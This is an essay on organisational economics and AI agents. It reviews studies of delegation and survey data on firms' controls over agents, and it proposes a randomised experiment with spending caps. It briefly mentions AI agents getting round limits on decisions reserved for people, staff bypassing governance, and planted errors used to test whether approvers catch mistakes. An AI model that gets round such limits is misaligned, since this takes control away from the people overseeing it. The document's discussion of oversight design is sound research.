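The researchers arranged the delegation themselves and measured what the government gained from it, so their results don't show whether officials would choose to delegate more if they could write such limits. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the experiment, concludes that checks before a purchase probably do more harm than good in many places, and recommends more autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards. It also warns that autonomy might eventually attract dishonest officers, although taking power away from auditors might attract better auditors.

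### Who gets the information

Firms also move decisions up or down the hierarchy as information becomes available. In *Technology, Information, and the Decentralization of the Firm*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2007) model a principal who knows only what is publicly known about a new technology. Her manager knows more but may use that knowledge for his own ends. As public information improves, she needs the manager's knowledge less and has more reason to decide for herself.

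The model predicts that firms decentralise more when the experience of other firms is a poor guide, as it is for young firms, firms close to the technological frontier, and firms whose surroundings vary a lot. Acemoglu and colleagues found these patterns among French and British firms in the 1990s. These are correlations, and firms at the frontier may also delegate more because they have more capable managers.

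*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) models a plant manager who learns to solve the most common problems and refers the others to headquarters. In the model, she decides more herself when better access to information makes learning easier, and less when better communication makes it easier to refer problems.

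An example shows how strong these opposite effects can be. Learning to handle every type of problem would cost a manager $8,000 a year, and referring every problem would take up $10,000 of headquarters' time. Frequency falls linearly from the most common type to the rarest, so a manager who learns a share z of the types can handle 1 − (1 − z)² of the cases. She should keep learning until the next type costs as much to learn as it saves in referrals, which happens when 8,000 = 10,000 × 2(1 − z).

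| Costs | Types she learns | Cases she settles alone |
|---|---|---|
| Learning $8,000, referring $10,000 | 60% | 84% |
| Learning falls to $4,000 | 80% | 96% |
| Referring falls to $5,000 | 20% | 36% |

The researchers tested the theory using 2006 telephone interviews with plant managers at manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries, matched to records of the firms' software. The largest sample had 950 plants. One question asked about a mandate, the amount a plant manager could invest without prior authorisation from headquarters. The others asked who really decided on hiring, new products and marketing.

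Managers had more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which brings data on production, orders, stocks and finance into one system, and less autonomy in firms with intranets. Each difference was about 0.19 standard deviations on an index combining the four questions.

Other theories fit this pattern less well. Both technologies should have led to centralisation if they simply helped headquarters see what managers were doing, or to decentralisation if they mainly helped plants coordinate with each other. Controlling for managers' bonuses and the pay rise that came with promotion hardly changed the results, which suggests that the effects didn't depend on pay incentives. Bloom and colleagues call this a crude test because it leaves out other kinds of incentive.

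The software may not have caused the differences, because firms that already give their managers freedom may be more likely to buy ERP software. Bloom and colleagues therefore used the fact that firms closer to Walldorf, the German town where the ERP company SAP is based, were more likely to adopt ERP. For intranets, they used differences in telecommunication prices between countries, which matter most in industries that rely heavily on intranets. Both methods supported the theory, but the estimated effect of ERP became roughly nine or ten times as large as in the simple comparison. That large a jump calls for caution, and the researchers acknowledge that distance and prices predicted adoption less strongly than they would have liked.

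### Authority that headquarters can take back

A company can't tell an independent supplier how to run its factory. If it owns the supplier, it can let the factory's manager decide most things and step in when headquarters is better placed to solve a problem. In *Come Together*, Alfaro, Bloom and colleagues (2022) argue that being able to choose who decides is one of the main benefits of ownership.

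In a hypothetical company, headquarters' solution to any problem is worth $7,000, while the factory manager's is worth $10,000 for half of all problems and $4,000 for the other half. Permanently giving the manager every decision would yield $7,000 on average, the same as delegating none. If headquarters can choose after seeing each problem, it delegates the half that the manager solves better and gets $8,500 on average. The power to take authority back therefore makes delegation worthwhile in this example.

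Alfaro and colleagues combined ownership records with the same kind of survey, covering plants in 20 countries. Firms that owned more of their supply chain also gave their plant managers more autonomy. This fits the theory, but a third factor could explain both. For example, a firm with a very profitable product might have reason to buy more suppliers and to give each of them more freedom.

In the study's main tests of delegation, on 2,889 observations, managers had more autonomy when their plants made inputs that accounted for more of the final product's value. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 0.07 standard deviations more delegation, and the effect came mostly from the most valuable quarter of inputs. In the theory, headquarters delegates these decisions because imposing its own mediocre solution would lose more value when the input contributes more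 to the final product.

That finding counts against a simple rule of delegating only what is unimportant, but it depends on the manager being better at solving the problem. Firms also delegated more to plants in industries where suppliers were more productive on average, which may mean that those managers were more capable. Variation in suppliers' productivity within an industry had no significant effect on delegation, although firms were more likely to own suppliers where it varied more.

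### Keeping control at a price

Information and revocable authority can explain why a principal who wants the best result delegates more or less, but some people also want control for its own sake. Fehr and colleagues tested this with a laboratory version of Aghion and Tirole's model, in which the principal and the agent could each pay for a better chance of learning which projects were good. Before either paid, the principal could give the agent her right to choose the project.

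Principals delegated only about 40% of the time when doing so would have raised their expected income. They weren't unduly pessimistic about the agents, and given what they expected the agents to do, delegation would have been profitable in a clear majority of cases.

Much of the reluctance seems to come from a dislike of being overruled. Principals who delegated, discovered their best project and then saw the agent pick a different one were significantly less likely to delegate in the next round than those who discovered nothing and received the same payoff from the agent's choice. In a separate treatment, principals who delegated always stayed uninformed, so they could never be overruled. Principals delegated more often in this treatment, even though delegation was less profitable.

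Fehr and colleagues suggest that principals want to avoid regret. A principal has more to regret if she learns the right answer after giving up her authority, because she then knows exactly what she has lost.

Authority also changed how hard people worked. People with authority spent more on finding good projects than would have maximised their earnings. Between 30% and 50% of those without it made no effort, although a small effort cost very little. The model predicted the direction of behaviour well, but both groups reacted to authority more strongly than it predicted.

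Even a little control can make people more willing to rely on a machine. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked participants to forecast students' results on a standardised test, with bonuses for accuracy. Participants first chose whether to use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect. In the first experiment, about a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast slightly. In a second experiment, how much they could adjust the forecasts made little difference.

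Letting people adjust a model's forecasts can reduce the overall error even if the adjustments make those forecasts worse, as long as enough more people use the model. Suppose people are off by 20 points on average, the model by 15, and the model with people's adjustments by 16. If a third of people use the fixed model and the rest make their own forecasts, the average error is 18.3 points. If three-quarters use the adjustable model instead, the average error falls to 17.

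This experiment is now mainly of historical interest, as its participants had never used anything like today's AI agents. When Cheng and Chouldechova tried to repeat it in their own *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2023), they had difficulty reproducing the effect and confirmed it only in part. They also found that people were more willing to use a model if they could choose its type of algorithm, but not if they could choose which facts it used. Letting people both choose the algorithm and adjust the forecasts worked no better than either alone. People do seem to want some control, but the jump from a third to three-quarters is probably a poor guide to what a firm should expect.

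### When limits reduce effort

Limits can also backfire by offending the person they apply to. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) gave each agent 120 units of experimental money and let the agent pass some of it to a principal, who received double the amount. The principal could first require a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 units, depending on the treatment.

*Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2010) separates the direct effect of a minimum on agents who would have given less from the indirect effect of agents' reactions to being controlled. With a minimum of 10, an agent who would have given nothing now gives 10, which is worth 20 to the principal. An agent who would have given 40 but resents the rule might give 25, and the principal loses 30. If these are the only two types, the rule lowers the principal's average income when more than 40% of agents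 resent it.

In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, agents resented minimums of 5 and 10 enough to make them unprofitable for the principal. A clear majority of agents gave less when the principal imposed one of these minimums, and most principals foresaw this and set no minimum. At 20, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The loss also disappeared when the experimenters imposed a minimum of 10, so agents seem to have objected more to the principal's decision to control them than to the limit itself.

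Ploner and colleagues repeated the treatments with minimums of 5 and 10, using 364 students in Germany and Italy, and got largely conflicting results. The indirect effect was mostly small and rarely outweighed the direct one. They concluded that the original result probably reflected the characteristics of its participants.

Their participants nevertheless said in a questionnaire that a controlling boss would make them less motivated, just as the original participants had. When another 228 people played for a flat fee, so their choices didn't affect anyone's pay, control backfired again. People may therefore object to limits more in principle than when their own money is at stake. An employer who only asks staff how they would feel about a new rule could easily overestimate its effect on their work.

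### What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent has no pride to hurt, so a limit that some employees would resent should not reduce its effort. That indirect effect should disappear, while the direct effect of the limit should remain. Language models learn from human writing and could conceivably imitate a resentful employee, but a firm can check this by giving an agent the same tasks with and without the limit. The low effort of people without authority in Fehr and colleagues' experiment shouldn't carry over to agents either. These findings still apply to any employees who work alongside the agent. If staff react as Falk and Kosfeld's participants did, they may mind a limit less when it comes from a regulator than when their own manager chose it.

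The Pakistani result applies only partly to AI agents. Bandiera and colleagues found that autonomy led officers to spend more time on procurement, and that this lowered prices only where auditors caused delays. An AI agent doesn't need autonomy to search for longer, so a firm shouldn't expect to save 9% by giving it a spending cap. But delay comes from the approver, so a cap would help human and AI buyers similarly where slow approval makes them miss a discount or a deadline.

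The findings on information should carry over best to AI agents, because they concern what each side knows and how much effort it takes to ask. An AI agent can learn about a new type of purchase with very little effort, which corresponds to the second row of the table and favours letting it decide. But a firm that lets managers approve purchases with one tap on a phone has also made referral easier, as in the third row, which could reduce what the agent decides alone. The effect may be smaller than with intranets, because the tap saves time in sending the question but not in working out the answer.

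Acemoglu and colleagues' result may not apply to every kind of public information. Public information about sign-in services helps the firm choose one itself, which gives it less reason to delegate. Public information about how reliably a particular AI agent chooses could have the opposite effect, by showing that the agent deserves more trust. A rule that requires agents to keep detailed records might produce both kinds of information, so it isn't obvious whether the rule would increase or reduce delegation.

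Being able to take authority back should also be valuable with AI agents, as long as the firm sees what kind of problem has come up before the agent acts on it. A headquarters usually has time to step in when a factory has to choose new equipment, but an AI agent may find a vendor and sign a contract within minutes. To get the same benefit, the firm has to specify in advance which problems should make the agent stop, or restrict the agent to purchases that can be canceled.

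The principal is still a person, so she still wants control. Letting a manager change an agent's choice slightly, for example by picking between two acceptable plans, might persuade her to use an agent she would otherwise refuse, even if her changes don't improve the result. The older experiments don't show how large this effect would be with AI agents, because the other party was a fellow participant or a simple forecasting model. People might mind being overruled by software more or less than being overruled by a colleague.

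A dislike of being overruled would also affect how a firm should report what its agents do. A manager who is notified of every purchase will regularly see choices she would not have made, and she may withdraw the agent's authority even though it is doing well on average. A monthly summary of costs and errors would show her fewer of these choices, but it would also make her less likely to notice a real problem, so somebody else would have to check a sample of individual purchases.

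## Evidence from firms that use AI

Firms with clear policies on AI tend to use more of it. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, which can't easily show whether the policies are the cause. The best data also concern tools that people use in their own work, such as chatbots, rather than agents. An accountant who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract hands over some work but almost no authority. A policy that makes accountants use chatbots more might not make their firm more willing to let an agent sign contracts.

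### Company policy and staff use of AI tools

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at some 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, such as accounting, law and software development. About 43% said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, 21% said it allowed them to, and 6% said it prohibited them. Among otherwise similar workers, 83% of those who were encouraged had used a chatbot for work, compared with 47% of those who were not. The figures for daily use were 21% and 8%.

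Employers didn't choose at random whom to encourage, so Humlum and Vestergaard checked several other explanations. The results held when they accounted for each firm's age, size and productivity, and for each worker's tasks. People who already use chatbots a lot may be more likely to notice that their employer approves, so the researchers also relied on what a worker's colleagues said about the employer's policy, and the results still held.

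Some employers may still have encouraged chatbots because their staff were already keen, but this would have to happen very consistently to explain the whole gap. Suppose encouragement had no effect, and 90% of workers at keen workplaces used chatbots, compared with 40% elsewhere. To produce the Danish figures, 86% of the workplaces with encouragement would have to be keen, but only 14% of those without. The firm characteristics that Humlum and Vestergaard measured explained 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so keenness would have to matter far more than any of those. Employers' policies probably caused some of the gap.

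However, encouraging AI use is very different from limiting it. Many of these employers also offered training or a chatbot set up for the firm. The workers who were not encouraged presumably included some who were free to use chatbots and some whose employers had banned them. The Danish results therefore show that employers can influence how much their staff use AI, but not that restrictions would have the same effect as encouragement.

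American data show a similar pattern. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) used repeated Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 US employees from 2023 to early 2026. Employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week.

A clear strategy may have little to do with written rules. The employees who reported one were mostly at organisations where they trusted their leaders and received helpful feedback, and Makridis suggests that they infer the strategy from how their managers behave. Makridis also followed people who changed jobs, which helps to rule out lasting differences between individuals, but did so to study the effects of AI use, not its causes. Frequent use was associated with more burnout where the strategy was unclear, and tended to be associated with less where it was clear.

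The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) found that 66% of employees used agentic AI at organisations that communicated clearly about it, compared with 39% at those that didn't. Only 9% of employees at vice-president level or above said their organisation had failed to explain its strategy on AI agents clearly, but 21% of those below that level did. Executives in a survey could therefore describe a policy as clear when many of their staff find it unclear.

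The order of events is easier to establish in British data. *More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) matched firms' answers about their management practices in 2020 with their use of AI in 2023. In the main analysis of 1,292 firms, those with more structured management in 2020 were more likely to use AI three years later. Practices for monitoring performance, such as tracking targets, were the strongest predictor.

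Few firms can have adopted these practices because of AI, since the tools didn't yet exist. Coyle and colleagues also found that the practices didn't predict the use of robots or specialised software, which suggests that well-run firms don't simply buy more technology of every kind. A firm that already measures its results may find it easier to tell whether an AI system is working. This fits the claim that oversight encourages delegation, although the survey covered monitoring in general, not rules for AI. Among firms with several sites, those that let local sites decide on product development were also more likely to use AI. Firms that delegate to people may therefore be more willing to try AI, whatever rules they write for it.

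*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. Each manager watched a short video on AI's effect on productivity, its potential to replace workers, or basic facts about AI companies. The video about replacing workers reduced managers' intentions to adopt or promote AI by 0.4–0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who saw it scored below the average of those who saw the basic facts. The productivity video had no significant average effect.

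Managers at firms with clearer AI policies were more willing to adopt AI, but the researchers hadn't assigned those policies at random. Managers with more training, more decision-making authority and teams that already used AI were also more willing, and any of these traits may be more common at firms with clear policies. The videos had their effect without changing any rule. Even if a firm sets careful limits for its agents, managers could still hold back because they fear for their teams' jobs.

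Firms differ widely in how much they use AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026. They found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share was 50–60%. Most firms that used AI did so in three or fewer functions.

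Staff used AI for their own tasks in 23% of firms, five percentage points more than the share of firms that used AI in a business function. At least one firm in 20 therefore had staff who used AI although the firm had not adopted it. A survey of official adoption alone would miss this use.

An older survey comes closer to supporting the claim that limits encourage use. Computer Weekly's *Managers want generative AI, but workers need more help* (2024) describes a January 2024 survey of more than 10,000 desk workers by Slack, a workplace messaging company. Workers at companies with AI guidelines were nearly six times as likely to have tried AI tools as those at companies without guidelines. Even workers whose guidelines restricted AI use were more likely to have tried it than workers with no guidelines.

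About a quarter of all the workers had tried AI for work, so if half had guidelines, roughly 43% of those with guidelines and 7% of those without would have tried it. Staff may well have hesitated to try a new tool without knowing whether it was allowed. But a company where nobody wanted to use AI also had little reason to write guidelines. Slack's owner, Salesforce, also sells AI products. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it asked whether people had ever tried a tool at a time when most had not.

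### What firms let agents decide

EY has published the most direct comparison of organizations' controls on AI agents with the authority they give those agents. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (December 2026) announced the results. EY and the research company Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). EY advises companies on governing AI, so it benefits if controls appear profitable.

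In the survey, 41% of leaders said their organisation let agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% said their organisation could monitor most or all of its agents, detect problems and recover from them, which EY calls an "agentic chain of control". Leaders of organisations with these controls answered quite differently from the rest.

| Leaders' answer | With the full controls | Without them |
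|---|---|---|
| Willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval | 54% | 33% |
| Willing to let agents handle regulatory filings without prior human approval | 46% | 24% |
| Saving time or money on tasks is a leading benefit of agents | 64% | 39% |
| Stopped every incorrect action from taking effect, if there were any | 77% | 62% |

Only about 105 of the organisations had the full controls, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as 54% to 33%.

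The controls in EY's definition are closer to after-the-fact review than to a mandate. If they make leaders readier to delegate, the reason may be that a firm can more safely stop requiring approvals once it can undo mistakes. In that case, the survey would provide little evidence about spending caps. It also measured willingness to delegate, and leaders who are willing in principle may still require approval in practice.

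Many organisations delegate without such controls, so the controls aren't a precondition for giving agents authority. Even if every organisation with the full controls let agents make material decisions, about 85% of those that allowed this would still lack them. The controls can also explain only a little of the current willingness to delegate, because so few organisations have them. Even if they caused the whole 21-point gap for financial transactions, they would add little more than one percentage point to the average across all organisations.

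### How the wording changes the answer

Other surveys differ widely on how much firms delegate to agents. The accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton found that 95% of organisations don't let agents make high-stakes decisions without human review, according to Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*. *Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports a Harvard Business Review survey on whether companies trusted agents to run their core processes alone. By contrast, more than half of the 3,600 decision-makers in a survey described in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) said that their AI could act on its own.

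| Reported in | What the question covered | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Pogorelec | AI can act on its own | More than 50% |
| EconoTimes | Agents may make or approve material business decisions | 41% |
| EconoTimes | Agents may initiate financial transactions | 21% |
| EconoTimes | Agents may sign and execute contracts | 19% |
| Lichtenberg | The company fully trusts agents to run core processes alone | 6% |
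| Insurance Business | Agents may make high-stakes decisions without human review | At most 5% |

These answers don't necessarily conflict. A purchasing agent's choice of a $4,000 subscription might be a material decision but not a high-stakes one. If a manager approves the choice without reading it, one executive might say that the agent decides, referring to real authority, while another might say that a person reviews every decision, referring to formal authority.

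The sponsors also benefit from different kinds of alarming findings. Grant Thornton sells advice on governing AI, and Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reports the firm's finding that nearly eight in ten executives thought their company couldn't pass an AI governance audit. An adviser can use a low figure for safeguards to sell controls, or a high figure for agents' authority to show that the controls are urgent. The data can be accurate in both cases, but the incentive to sell affects which questions a sponsor asks and which answers it puts in the headline.

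### A sudden fall and widespread delays

Some firms seem to have become more cautious during 2026. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked its readers and panel members about production changes, which are changes to software a firm already uses in its business. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that among organisations using autonomous agents, the share that allowed, or planned to allow, AI agents to make some of these changes without human review fell from 75% in July to 56% in August.

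The headline figure includes both current practice and plans. In August, 32% already allowed such changes for specific low-risk agents or tasks, and 24% were building systems to allow them within a year. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

VentureBeat questioned different people each month, and they chose whether to take part. Only 140 people responded in August, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. A larger share of the August respondents had the final say over AI purchases, but that doesn't explain the fall, since support among people with the final say dropped from 88% to 61%. The respondents may have differed in other ways, though. The share using OpenAI's own tools for testing AI systems rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which is implausibly fast for a stable group of companies. VentureBeat gains readers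 from striking results, although it has less direct interest in selling controls than a consulting firm does.

If the fall was real, bad experiences are a plausible reason. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before using it, 61% said that an agent or AI feature had passed its tests in the past year and then caused a failure that customers noticed. But the survey can't show whether approval rules reduce delegation overall. A firm that brings back human approval reduces its agents' discretion by definition, but it might also let them prepare far more changes than before, which the survey question would not measure.

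An IBM survey more directly suggests that oversight can delay the use of AI. EconoTimes reports that 75% of respondents said governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action, while 48% said agents were acting across workflows. IBM sells AI governance software, which it could offer as a remedy for these delays.

A delay doesn't show that a firm delegated less. An agent may wait a day for permission and still do the task, or an employee may get impatient and do it by hand. Only firms that use agents can report such delays, so complaints could be most common where firms delegate the most. To tell whether governance reduced delegation, IBM would have to know how many tasks people took back from agents, or never gave them, because of the wait.

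### Other reasons why rules and delegation go together

Large firms are more likely to use AI, and they probably have more formal rules in general. This could produce a gap like EY's even if controls made no difference. Suppose 61% of large organisations and 26% of small ones would let agents handle financial transactions without approval, whatever controls they had. If 80% of the organisations with full controls were large, compared with 20% of the others, then 54% of those with full controls and 33% of the others would allow it, which are the figures EY reported.

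EY could check this by comparing organisations of the same size. Size may matter less for AI tools than for agents, since Humlum and Vestergaard found that large Danish firms were no more likely than smaller ones to encourage chatbot use. But large firms were more likely to have their own chatbot, and the controls in EY's survey probably cost more to set up than a policy of encouraging use.

Heavy use can also lead firms to write rules. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance per year of causing an incident serious enough to make the firm introduce full controls. A firm with two agents would have a 19% chance of introducing them within a year, and a firm with 20 agents an 88% chance. A survey at the end of the year would find far more agents at firms with controls, even if the controls had slightly reduced the number. In EY's survey, 99% of leaders reported at least one problem or near miss with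 an agent in the previous 12 months, so many firms have had a reason to introduce controls, although EY didn't ask how serious the problems were.

Coyle and colleagues avoid most of this problem by measuring management three years before AI use. A similar study of agents would need to record each firm's rules before the firm gave its agents any authority. Even then, a third factor might explain both the rules and the delegation, such as a chief executive who cares about AI and hires people to manage it. Wiles and colleagues faced the same difficulty with firms that had chosen to list AI agents on their organisational charts.

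Hidden differences between firms can also make rules look less useful than they are. A bank may set strict limits on agents and delegate little to them because its mistakes are expensive. Comparing the bank with a software start-up that has no rules would suggest that limits discourage delegation, even though the bank might not have used agents at all without the limits.

Some firms without oversight rules let their AI agents act freely, while others use no agents. The same rule could reduce delegation in the first group and increase it in the second, so the result of a survey that combines them depends mostly on how many of each it includes.

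### Rules that people get round

Almost every large company now has an AI policy, so having one can no longer explain much. In September, EY (2026) published a separate US poll of 202 senior AI decision-makers at listed companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Neely (2026) reports in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* that 98% of the companies had a formal AI governance policy. That leaves only about four without one, too few for a useful comparison.

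Among the companies using or testing agents, 47% said someone had bypassed governance at some point to meet a deadline, and roughly half hadn't updated their policies to cover agents. Across the whole poll, 26% couldn't detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. The EMA survey found a similar gap between the limits firms had written down and those they enforced.

Technology companies seem especially willing to run AI projects without permission. EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports that 52% of AI projects within departments had no formal approval or oversight, and that 85% of technology leaders prioritized reaching the market quickly over exhaustive checks. Agents in these companies may have a lot of authority because nobody applied the rules. If a survey recorded only a company's policy and its agents' authority, these companies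 would still look like evidence that rules and delegation go together.

Employees who hide their AI use can also distort comparisons between companies. Suppose 40% of staff use AI at each of two companies, one that bans it and one that allows it for certain tasks. If half of the users at the company with the ban deny it, a survey will find that 20% of staff use AI there and 40% at the other, so the limited permission will seem to have doubled AI use. Employees have less reason to hide their use from an outside researcher, so the Danish survey, which went out through the national statistics office, is probably more reliable on this point than one run by an employer.

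Firms can reduce the problem by measuring whether rules work instead of whether they exist. Neely reports that 92% of organisations that put AI projects through a formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews changed some decisions about whether to proceed. A policy that never changes a decision might be unnecessary, or everyone might be avoiding it.

### A study that could separate cause from effect

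A large firm could test the claim by introducing mandates in different teams at different times, in random order. Suppose it has 72 teams that may use a purchasing agent, and a manager in each team must currently approve every purchase. The firm replaces this approval rule with a spending cap in 18 teams in January, and in another 18 at the start of each of the next three quarters. During the first three quarters, it can compare teams that have changed with similar teams still waiting. A new AI model or a budget cut would affect both groups, so the firm would not mistake its effect for that of the cap.

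This would show what happens when a cap replaces approvals, but not whether the cap itself matters. Teams might delegate more only because they no longer have to wait for a signature. The firm should therefore give half the teams in each group a cap of $1,000 and the other half a cap of $10,000. To limit losses, it could include only purchases it can cancel.

The most informative comparison would then be the share of purchases under $1,000 that managers give to the agent, since it may make these under either cap. If managers delegate more of them when the cap is $1,000, it is probably because the agent can't make larger ones. Counting all purchases would hide this effect, because an agent with the lower cap can't make the larger purchases however much its manager trusts it. Managers also shouldn't be able to lower the cap themselves, or the two groups could end up with the same limits.

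The three views of oversight make different predictions about this experiment, although more than one could turn out to be right.

| View | What the firm would find |
|---|---|
| Limits encourage delegation | Managers hand over more small purchases under the $1,000 cap than under the $10,000 cap |
| Approval leaves the agent in control | Approvers miss most errors, and the quality of purchases hardly changes when approvals end |
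| Oversight holds delegation back | Managers hand over more purchases when approvals end, by a similar amount under either cap |

The firm should measure delegation from the agents' records, because managers may not know how much they delegate. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) took this approach to consumers' financial decisions. It classified 1.5 million real ChatGPT and Gemini conversations, from 6,304 people in the United States and India, by how much authority the user gave the AI. People often asked for information or help with a judgement but rarely let the AI carry out a financial decision. Counting all financial use of AI as delegation would therefore have greatly overstated how much people delegated.

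Planted errors, like those in Anthropic's test, would show whether approvals gave managers real control before the change. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests the same measure for companies that develop advanced AI. It also suggests listing the decisions that only people may authorise and keeping a record of agents that get round this limit. The purchasing study would need a similar record. Researchers should also check expense claims and network traffic for unapproved AI tools, because a team that appears to have stopped delegating may have moved to a tool the firm can't see.

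A study of this size could detect only fairly large effects. Suppose the share of small purchases that managers delegate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across teams, and a team's share before the change correlates at 0.8 with its share afterwards. With 36 teams under each cap, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 8 points. Without records from before the change, the difference would have to be about 13 points for the same chance of detection. The 300-person firm in the earlier examples would have too few teams, so several such firms would have to run the experiment together.

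The analysis also has to allow for trust that grows over time. Suppose a cap raises delegation by 5 points in its first quarter and by a total of 15 from the second quarter on. When the April teams get the cap, they gain 5 points while the January teams gain another 10. Comparing the April teams with the January teams would make it look as if the cap had reduced delegation by 5 points. The firm should compare each group only with teams that don't yet have the cap, and keep records for several quarters after the last change.

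Managers also talk to each other, so a team still waiting for its cap might hear that the agent works well and start using it more, or it might postpone purchases until the cap arrives. The firm could reduce this problem by introducing the cap to all teams in a department at once, but it would then have fewer independent groups to compare.

Companies sometimes accept random assignment. In *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) registered a trial with founders of new companies in an eight-week training programme. The trial randomly varies how much the founders learn about AI and how strongly the programme encourages them to build it into their businesses. A similar programme could give founders an AI agent and randomly vary the limits on it, although founders who apply for AI training are probably more willing to delegate than most managers.

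A survey experiment would be a cheaper start. Researchers could show managers the same purchasing agent with randomly assigned caps and ask which tasks they would give it. People tend to favour limits when researchers ask. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which covered 289 US adults and 45 possible uses of agents, participants often wanted AI to do much of the work while a person stayed involved or kept the final say. But a manager who likes the idea of a capped agent may still never use one, so a firm could use the survey to choose which caps to test but would still need to run the test.
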